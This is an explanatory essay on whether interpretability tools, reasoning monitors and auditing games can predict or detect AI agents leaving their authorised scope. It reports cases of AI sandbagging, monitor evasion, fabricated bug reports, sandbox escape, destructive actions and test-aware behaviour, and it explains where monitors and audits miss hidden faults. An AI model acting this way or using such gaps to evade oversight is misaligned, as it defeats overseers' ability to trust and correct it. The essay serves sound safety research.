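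The firm could feed the closed model's transcripts to an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. The probe can detect what a text is about, and Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for finding flaws in a dataset. But the probe can't reveal a state of the closed model that left no trace in the text, because the open model computes its own activations from the text alone.

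If the firm runs an open model instead, it gets full access to the activations but may have to accept a less capable agent. It also has to recheck the probe whenever it updates or fine-tunes the model, because the same concept may lie in a different direction afterward. A model with a different number of activations per layer needs a new probe.

A criminal with an open model has the same access and little reason to use it for safety. Anthropic could monitor the activations of the Claude models that the spies used in 2025, but no developer can monitor a copy that runs on the criminal's own computers. Published research on activations may even help such attackers, and Lee and colleagues list defence against interpretability-informed attacks as an open problem in the field.

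## Can tracing a model's computation or reading its reasoning show what it will do next?

A probe may show the security firm that its agent is about to log in to the supplier's server, but not why. An explanation would be more useful if it also covered situations that nobody has tried. For example, if the firm knew that its agent recognises the supplier's machines only by the names in the contract, it could predict that the agent wouldn't recognise a machine that the contract doesn't name. Researchers look for such explanations by tracing the computation inside a model and by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Plausible explanations of past behaviour are easy to find, so the test is whether an explanation predicts what the model will do with inputs that weren't used to find it.

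### Replacing one internal value

In activation patching, researchers replace one of the values that a model computes with the value from another run, and see whether the output changes. Suppose a tiny model adds up three internal values to get a score for logging in to a server, and converts the score to a probability with the same formula as a probe. The firm runs it on two prompts that differ only in who owns the server:

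| | A | B | C | Score | Probability of logging in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Client's server | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| Supplier's server | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 12% |
| Supplier's server with the client's A | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Supplier's server with the client's B | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

Copying A makes the model treat the supplier's server like the client's, while copying B makes little difference. A therefore seems to carry the information about who owns the server.

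Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something similar with groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". They suspected that it first worked out the state, so they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

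Patching can miss a value that matters. If the tiny model kept a second copy of A and used whichever copy was larger, lowering one copy in the client's run would change nothing, and the firm might conclude that neither copy mattered. Patching can also make an irrelevant value look important. A value that is zero in every ordinary run has no effect in normal use, but setting it to 4 may change the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which doesn't happen in ordinary runs either. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of patching's weaknesses, including a 2023 paper in which Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe an "interpretability illusion".

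### Mapping a single answer

A large model computes far too many values to patch one by one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore map the computation behind a single output token as an attribution graph. They first train a simpler replacement model, in which learned features substitute for part of each layer. Their largest replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

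The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the likely outputs. An arrow from node *s* to node *t* shows how much *s* contributes to *t*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of *s*, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5. A "capital" feature might contribute another 2. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph also has error nodes for what the features miss. If an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 4, and the features leave an eighth of it unexplained.

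The errors are large. Ameisen and colleagues tested their best replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts chosen to exclude easy cases, and it picked the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. When they study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the replacement missed, so its outputs match the original's exactly. They would match even if the explanation were wrong.

Interventions in the original model provide better evidence. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Changes in the two models had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. So the graphs are probably more reliable about the next step in a computation than about its distant consequences.

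Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they stress that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but can't guarantee it.

In one failure relevant to offensive use, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a disguised request for malicious code. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also take as given which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. A graph of the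 firm's agent might likewise show that a line in the contract mattered without showing why the agent consulted that line rather than another.

By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can cause a mistake. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless other features suppress them. If the firm's agent left scope because something had suppressed a feature for "forbidden", the graph would show the login but not the suppressed feature.

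### What did the graphs predict?

Lindsey and colleagues come closest to a forecast in their work on poetry. They had the model Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Someone reading those features could therefore have narrowed down the last word before the line was written. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and a rhyme limits the options far more than a break-in does.

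For addition, Ameisen and colleagues found an explanation that went beyond a single prompt. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features compute the last digit, 5, while others estimate that the sum is around 92, and together they give 95. The researchers then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Among the features that were active on at least ten of these sums, they found connections that followed the same general pattern. That gives a researcher a reason to expect the model to use the same method on a sum that nobody has traced. But the researchers could list every possible input in advance, whereas the security firm can't list everything its agent might read on a stranger's server.

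### A different circuit for the same task

A circuit is the set of parts in a model, and the connections between them, that produce a behaviour. Franco and colleagues studied how much circuits vary between prompts. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". They varied the order of the names, used 15 wordings, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model got right.

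In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The model relied on a signal for the second item in a pair when the right answer was the second name, and on more general clues about sentence structure when it was the first. Someone who had traced only prompts where the second name was right might have concluded that the model picks the second name, and would have predicted the wrong answer for all the other prompts. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits depended mostly on the wording, so knowing which features of a prompt to vary in one model doesn't show which to vary in another.

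These groups could make forecasting easier, because a researcher may only need to trace a few prompts from each one. But Franco and colleagues didn't trace any wrong answers, so researchers can't use the groups to predict when a model will fail. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the signals were harder to interpret in the largest, Gemma-2 2B. Only 31% of its signals counted as interpretable under a statistical test, compared with 63% in GPT-2 Small and 50% in Pythia.

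Explanations also vary with the tracing method. For the sentences with names, an earlier method by two of the same researchers listed an average of 688 components per prompt in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 87 for the new method. The researchers believe many of the extra components were spurious. They also cite a 2025 study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, which found that circuits from another widely used method can vary greatly in structure.

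Two explanations can be equally good on every prompt tested. Suppose all the client's machines have addresses in one range and all the supplier's machines have addresses in another. One researcher finds a circuit that reads the owner's name, and a second finds one that reads the address. Both explanations correctly predict whether the agent will log in to each of 50 machines. Both circuits may be real, since Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated. To see which one prevails, the firm needs to test the agent on a supplier's machine with an address in the client's range, which it can set up on its copy of the network in an afternoon. In this case, the firm would still need the rehearsal, but tracing the circuits would help it choose what to test.

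### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, requires no access to its activations and can help predict what the model will do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope before they joined it, so someone reading their reasoning could have anticipated the attack. But the reasoning is text that the model generates, and it may leave out things that influenced the result.

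To test for such omissions, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size.

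The models mentioned hints least often when the hints appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to do worst with hints in metadata or in material about how a grader would score the answer. If unmentioned influences are this hard to predict, an operator can't rely on watching for a few suspicious kinds.

The rates also depend on how the answers are classified. In an earlier study of the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chance may also lower the rates, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, even at temperature zero. When such a change happens to match the hint, the hint did not influence the model, so there is no influence to mention.

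How much an operator learns also depends on which text they can see. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap may arise simply because final answers are usually much shorter and a keyword can appear in the reasoning without being an admission. A penetration tester who reads only the agent's final report will miss much of what appears in its reasoning.

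*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work, such as changing how the model frames the question at the start or adding a slight bias throughout. Suppose the professor's remark makes the model look harder for arguments in favour of C, and those arguments cause it to choose C. Someone who reads the arguments can predict that answer, but not that the model would choose B the next time the question came without the remark.

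*Thought Branches* restarts a model from different points in its reasoning and examines how the range of final answers changes. The firm could use this method on an open model. Suppose it cuts off a rehearsal after the third sentence of the agent's reasoning and generates 100 continuations, 2 of which leave scope. When it does the same after the fourth sentence, 40 leave scope. The risk of leaving scope therefore rose at the fourth sentence, whether or not that sentence gives the true reason. The firm could look for similar sentences in other runs, and only those runs would show whether such sentences are a reliable warning.

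### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing or is about to do. This standard is less demanding than faithfulness and matters more to operators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it underperformed on purpose without being detected. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

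These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also says Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests overall. But monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

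The change mainly affects how much an operator can infer from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Suppose one run in 100 will leave scope, and harmless runs never look suspicious. If reading the reasoning catches 80% of the bad runs, a run with nothing suspicious in it has a 0.2% chance of leaving scope. If it catches only 30%, the chance is 0.7%, which is not much lower than the original 1%. An open statement of intent, like those of the Hugging Face agents, would still be strong evidence in both cases. For an evaluator, a model that underperforms undetected can also appear less capable than it is.

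Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a "fragile" way to monitor agents.

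### Words that the model doesn't write

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers may have to look for the rest in the activations. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read some of it as words. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how much a small change in the activations *h* would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

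$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} \right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ approximates their usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then scores every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring ones. These are words the model is inclined to use at some point, though not necessarily next. Averaging over prompts reduces the weight of effects that appear on only a few of them. If a change in one direction raised the score for "fake" by 3 on one prompt in ten and had no effect on the others, its average effect would be only 0.3. A direction that raised the score by 2 on every prompt would have an average effect of 2.

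Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its name from a theory in neuroscience that compares conscious access to a small shared workspace, which many parts of the brain can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences, but it does show that many parts of the computation use the same representation. In one experiment, the researchers asked four questions about France and replaced the "France" pattern with "China" in the same way each time. The model answered with China's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers could therefore predict how one edit would change the answers to several different questions, which is more than most patching experiments show. But they were predicting the result of their own edit, and an operator wants to know what the model will do when nobody edits it.

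In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the lens just as the model changed course. "Fake" appeared when it wrote that it would add the bug, before it had written anything that suggested deception. Someone reading the lens would have had a short warning. Such warnings matter to anyone who uses an agent to look for vulnerabilities. The 2025 espionage group, for example, had to check all of Claude's findings by hand.

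Other lens readings would have produced false alarms. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. As the model read the executive's emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and just before it responded, the lens showed "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words may have appeared only because the model recognised the kind of scenario it was in. Such words would be an even weaker sign of misconduct in an authorised penetration test, where the agent has good reason to process words like "exploit" and "steal".

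The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in this scenario. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). This suggests that the model had avoided blackmail partly because it recognised the test, and that it might behave worse in a situation it took to be real. Nobody has tested this prediction by comparing the 7% with the model's behaviour in real use, and the researchers chose the words from the same six prompts on which they then measured the effect. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

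The lens does not show most of what a model does. According to Anthropic, the workspace can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without it, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a text, but almost entirely lost the ability to reason in several steps. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, Claude named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in Spanish. A well-practised skill can therefore bypass the workspace, and the researchers warn that misaligned behaviour might do so too if a model has practised it enough. An agent trained on thousands of break-ins could perhaps use stolen login details without relying on the workspace.

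The basic lens can also only show concepts that correspond to a single token. It might show "supplier" and "server", but not the idea that this server belongs to the supplier and is therefore out of scope.

### Comparing forecasts

Barez and colleagues survey the field and say it isn't clear whether current methods for tracing a model's mechanisms are good enough to handle the most important failures that ordinary testing handles badly. The security firm could test this on a failure common enough to measure, such as giving up. It would develop its rules on one set of rehearsals. In a second set, it would write down the probability that the model will give up after seeing the first 50 steps of each run, then let the run finish. The second set should use a different network, because a rule that works only on the first network would be little use with the next client.

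The Brier score, a standard way to score such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the agent gives up and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent gives up in 20% of runs. A forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16 without reading any of the agent's reasoning. Now suppose the reasoning looks discouraged in a fifth of the runs, and the agent gives up in 70% of those but only 7.5% of the rest. A forecaster who says 70% for the discouraged runs and 7.5% for the others scores about 0.10. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% instead scores 0.12, so overconfidence removes about a third of the improvement.

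The firm could then add the lens readings, using code Anthropic has released that works on open models, and see whether the score falls further. If it stays at 0.10, the readings add no information about giving up beyond what the firm could already read in the agent's reasoning. Attribution graphs would be harder to include, because the researchers who developed them still need considerable time and effort to understand a single graph, and an overnight run can contain thousands of actions.

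## Have interpretability audits found behaviour that other tests missed?

Comparing Brier scores only works for a failure that the firm has already seen many times. Auditors search a model for a tendency that nobody has seen yet, and if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. Researchers therefore practise on models with a deliberately hidden fault and count how often auditors find it.

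### Hiding a fault for others to find

In an auditing game, a red team trains a hidden aim or habit into a model, and a blue team tries to work out what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game in 2025. The red team taught a model to exploit loopholes in the way its work was scored, then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the aim. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, but he doesn't claim that they needed them. The game included no harmless models, so no team could make a false accusation.

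*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game involving sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The red team supplied five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and apply probes to their activations.

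The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. Most of the team's mistakes came from relying on what the models wrote. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues consider them significantly more effective than the outside methods. But the probes also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the team had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones.

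In a second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, since they can give every model this training without first identifying the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, though they warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to restore than one trained to do it on cue.

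### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to disclose it. For example, some always flattered the user, and others slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. A military unit would want to know about that bias before letting such a model choose targets. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

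The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and did not need access to the tested model's activations.

The five tools that used the activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, but many models then reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

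In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped reveal behaviour that ordinary conversation had usually missed. In 16 investigations by chat, an agent found only once that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the scepticism in 8 of 16 investigations. But with two of the outside tools, it found the scepticism 15 times. Outside tools also did better on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped there, while one outside tool succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations.

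These results may understate what the activations contain. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, which was a useful clue. A better investigator might have followed it up, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Outside methods also have serious gaps. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a planted loyalty that outside audits couldn't detect unless the auditors knew whom the model served. The automated auditor gave the loyal models scores close to those of ordinary ones. Even after the researchers told it who the beneficiary was and what triggered the loyalty, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits. Internal tools would be especially useful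 here because an auditor can't ask about every possible beneficiary.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours planted by fine-tuning are easier to detect than those that develop during longer training. A short round of fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that developed over months may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues, however, think their own models may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident. Their red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models never had to write out reasoning that an auditor could read.

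Planted faults may also give the wrong impression of which tools work best. In the discussion of Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a commenter argues that companies put far more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers put into practice models. A real model's answers might then reveal less than a practice model's, while its activations reveal just as much. If so, the ranking in AuditBench could reverse for real models. AuditBench can't settle this, but its results depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and in the hardest group no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

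Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, and the auditors know this. The benchmark therefore measures how often auditors miss a planted behaviour, but not how often they report one in a model that has none. Such false positives were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game.

### What developers found in their own models

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes its first large-scale search of training records for warning signs in the model's internal activity. It chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged records in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged records and removed those where the model was, for example, only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying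 groups.

In one record, the model searched the file system for the criteria by which its work would be graded while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it got around a restriction on its tools, and features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security became active. Anyone who read these records could have seen what the model did, so the features mainly helped Anthropic decide which of the many records to read.

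A third record is a better example of what internal access can add. The model had to delete some files, but because of a bug it had no tool for deleting, so it emptied them instead. This solution was valid, and a reviewer might have approved it, but a feature associated with guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. The company says it sometimes corrected training problems that the search had revealed.

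Anthropic also examined destructive actions by early versions of the model. Features that suggested awareness of breaking a rule were often active during these actions. When researchers altered these features, they found that the features made the action less likely in some situations and more likely in others. Anthropic had also derived activation patterns for positive emotions from stories about happy or excited characters. These patterns grew stronger before destructive actions and made them more likely. A monitor that checked only for signs of guilt could therefore fail to detect that a destructive action was coming.

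Outside tests can't measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested if the model doesn't write it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that Mythos Preview showed internal signs of considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* puts hidden awareness at 7.6% of interactions, presumably using a different sample or a stricter definition. Neither figure shows whether the suspicion affects behaviour, unlike Anthropic's experiment with suppressing it in Opus 4.6.

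It is less clear that such findings have affected a release. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a 24-hour hold before Anthropic let the model work as an agent on its internal systems. During the hold, a team that included interpretability researchers ran about a dozen checks. But *Overview*, another page of notes on the card, attributes the restricted public release to the model's skill at cyberattacks, which outside tests had measured.

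### Did an audit foresee the summer of 2026?

The Mythos Preview card reported that an early version of the model left a constrained environment and then posted how it had done so on public websites, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts. Anthropic could observe this from the model's outward behaviour, but interpretability tools added signs that the model was concealing some of its misconduct as it acted.

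Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, about six weeks before Mythos 5 began to act against real people in AISI's tests. It reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware of transgressing. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, though the model didn't always say it was aware. Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as low.

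An operator who combined these findings might have worried that a model that knowingly breaks rules, and often suspects it is being tested, would one day break rules on a real network it believed was fake. In one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 did come to believe that a real network was fake. But this connection is easier to make in hindsight. The card's summary didn't mention outside victims or false identities, and 9 out of 43 runs is hard to reconcile with a low risk, even allowing for AISI's unusual conditions.

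The findings could still have helped an operator choose a remedy. If Mythos 5 had exceeded its limits only because it misunderstood them, clearer instructions should have solved the problem. Evidence that it knew it was exceeding them was a reason to cut its connections instead.

The Hugging Face attack would have been even harder to foresee this way, because OpenAI's agents influenced one another. Anthropic's search scored one record at a time and the investigator in AuditBench questioned one model at a time, so neither method could have shown how a group of agents would behave.

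### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei argues that a deceptive model would behave well in tests, so testers can't rely on its behaviour to find deception. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of faults, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses in safeguards. He also expects better interpretability to help bound a model's possible errors. In April 2025 he bet that such scans would be reliable within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

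Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied about ten days later. He used to hold a similar view and agrees that behaviour is unreliable evidence. But he thinks interpretability also falls short of the standard of rigour expected of behavioural tests in this argument. Its tools miss things, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to rule out deception. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to show this reveals little.

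One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Another objected that existing explanations cover at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. The large errors in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model support the objection.

Amodei had already partly answered Nanda in his essay. He admits that researchers had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model that might contain a billion concepts, but he expects every advance to make diagnosis somewhat better. Nanda agrees, and wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because even an imperfect tool is useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. His doubts are strongest about superintelligent systems and very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A penetration tester might find a tool useful even if it caught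 only half the remaining faults.

Nanda has since become more pessimistic about full understanding, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

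In their review, Barez and colleagues share Amodei's premise that behavioural safety measures can fail against a deceptive model. But they are unsure whether current interpretability methods are good enough, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of these methods. The audits so far support Nanda's position on reliability. They also show that he was right to keep the tools, because the file-deletion record might have passed an ordinary review.

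### What a clean audit is worth

An auditor who finds a suspicious mechanism can check it by putting the model in a situation that should trigger the behaviour. If the model then misbehaves, the tool's usual false alarm rate no longer matters. The blue team in the sandbagging game accused three harmless models because it had no reliable check of this kind. An audit that finds nothing leaves nothing to test this way, so its value depends on how often the method misses real faults.

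Suppose a share *r* of models have a dangerous hidden aim, auditors miss it with probability *m*, and they check every finding, so they never accuse a harmless model. The chance that a model has a hidden aim despite a clean audit is then

$$P(\text{hidden aim} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{r\,m}{r\,m + (1-r)}$$

If one model in ten has such an aim, AuditBench's success rates would give these results:

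| Faults that auditors find | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---:|
| None | 10% |
| 22.2% (hardest models, average of all tools) | 8.0% |
| 58.0% (all models, best tool) | 4.5% |
| 86.6% (easiest models, best tool) | 1.5% |

A clean audit could therefore cut the risk by a fifth or by 85%, depending on which practice models the real model resembles. Nobody knows which it resembles, and if it resembles none of them, the audit might not reduce the risk at all. Anthropic's search of its training records has the same problem, because the company can say what it found in the records it reviewed but not how many worrying records the software scored too low to flag.

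The security firm could estimate its own miss rate with a small auditing game. One employee would plant a fault in ten copies of an open model, such as a habit of logging in to any backup server, and mix them with harmless copies. A colleague would try to identify the faulty ones. If the colleague found eight of the ten, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 3% to 56%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 5%, the firm would have to plant at least 59 faults and the colleague would have to find them all. The faults would also have to be of different kinds, because a test that repeated one fault would only measure how well the colleague finds that fault.

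## Can anyone prove that a model will stay within a limit?

A colleague who finds all 59 planted faults has provided evidence only about faults of those kinds. A mathematical proof would also cover kinds that nobody thought to plant. Engineers already use such proofs, called formal verification, on some control systems. To apply the method to an agent, they would first need a mathematical description of the model, the program that carries out its commands, and the network that responds. They would also need a definition of the forbidden outcome precise enough for a program to apply. Then they would have to show that the outcome can't occur in any case the description allows.

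Nobody can check those cases one at a time. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each position, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible answers of 20 tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion answers per second would need $10^{82}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Agents often write thousands of tokens, which makes the number of possible answers far larger.

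A proof therefore has to cover many cases at once. If a model computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, the result is between 1 and 4 for every possible input. But ranges lose information. If the next step subtracts this result from itself, the answer is always 0, but calculating with ranges only narrows it to between −3 and 3. Verification programs use more precise shapes than ranges, but they also lose some information at each step.

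### A tree of possible answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* takes a different route and adds up probabilities. It treats a model's possible answers to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token with the probability that the model gives it. The same idea works for an agent's commands. Imagine that the security firm's agent has just found the login details for the supplier's server:

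| What the agent does next | Probability | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Stops and asks the operator | 90% | Harmless |
| Logs in to the supplier's server | 1% | Harmful |
| Scans the client's network, then logs in to the supplier's server | 0.18% | Harmful |
| Scans the client's network, then does something else | 8.82% | Not yet explored |

The two harmful branches add up to 1.18%. Exploring more branches can't lower that total, so the agent's true probability of logging in is at least 1.18%. The firm can stop following a branch once the agent logs in, because nothing the agent does later can undo the login. The bound has no confidence level because the probabilities come directly from the model.

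This gives the firm a lower bound on how dangerous the agent is, but the firm wants an upper bound. It can calculate one for this small tree. The agent does no harm in 90% of cases, so the probability of a login is at most 10%. The same calculation is infeasible for long answers because the probability is spread over too many of them. If a model gives the most likely token a probability of 90% at every step, its most probable answer of 128 tokens still has a probability of only about one in 700,000. Someone would have to find an enormous number of harmless answers before their probabilities added up to 90%.

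The paper therefore gets its upper bounds from ordinary sampling, using the Clopper-Pearson interval. For a question about robbing a bank, at one temperature setting, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would give a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million and, with 95% confidence, at most 10%. Across the tests, the upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%. They were high mainly because the researchers allowed only 1,000 tokens per test, enough for roughly 11 to 95 sampled answers. More sampling would lower the bounds, but they would still hold only with a stated level of confidence, not with certainty.

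To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers use a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless answers. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the lower bound is weaker but still correct. Few uses of interpretability tolerate error this well. But the result depends on the judge. In several tests the judge was a list of three words, so even a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful.

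A lower bound can still refute a developer's claim. If the developer says that a prompt produces harmful answers less than once in ten million tries, a proven lower bound of one in a million shows that the claim is false for the judge used to identify harmful answers. A lower bound can't confirm any claim of safety, and it covers only one prompt.

### Does understanding a model lead to a bound?

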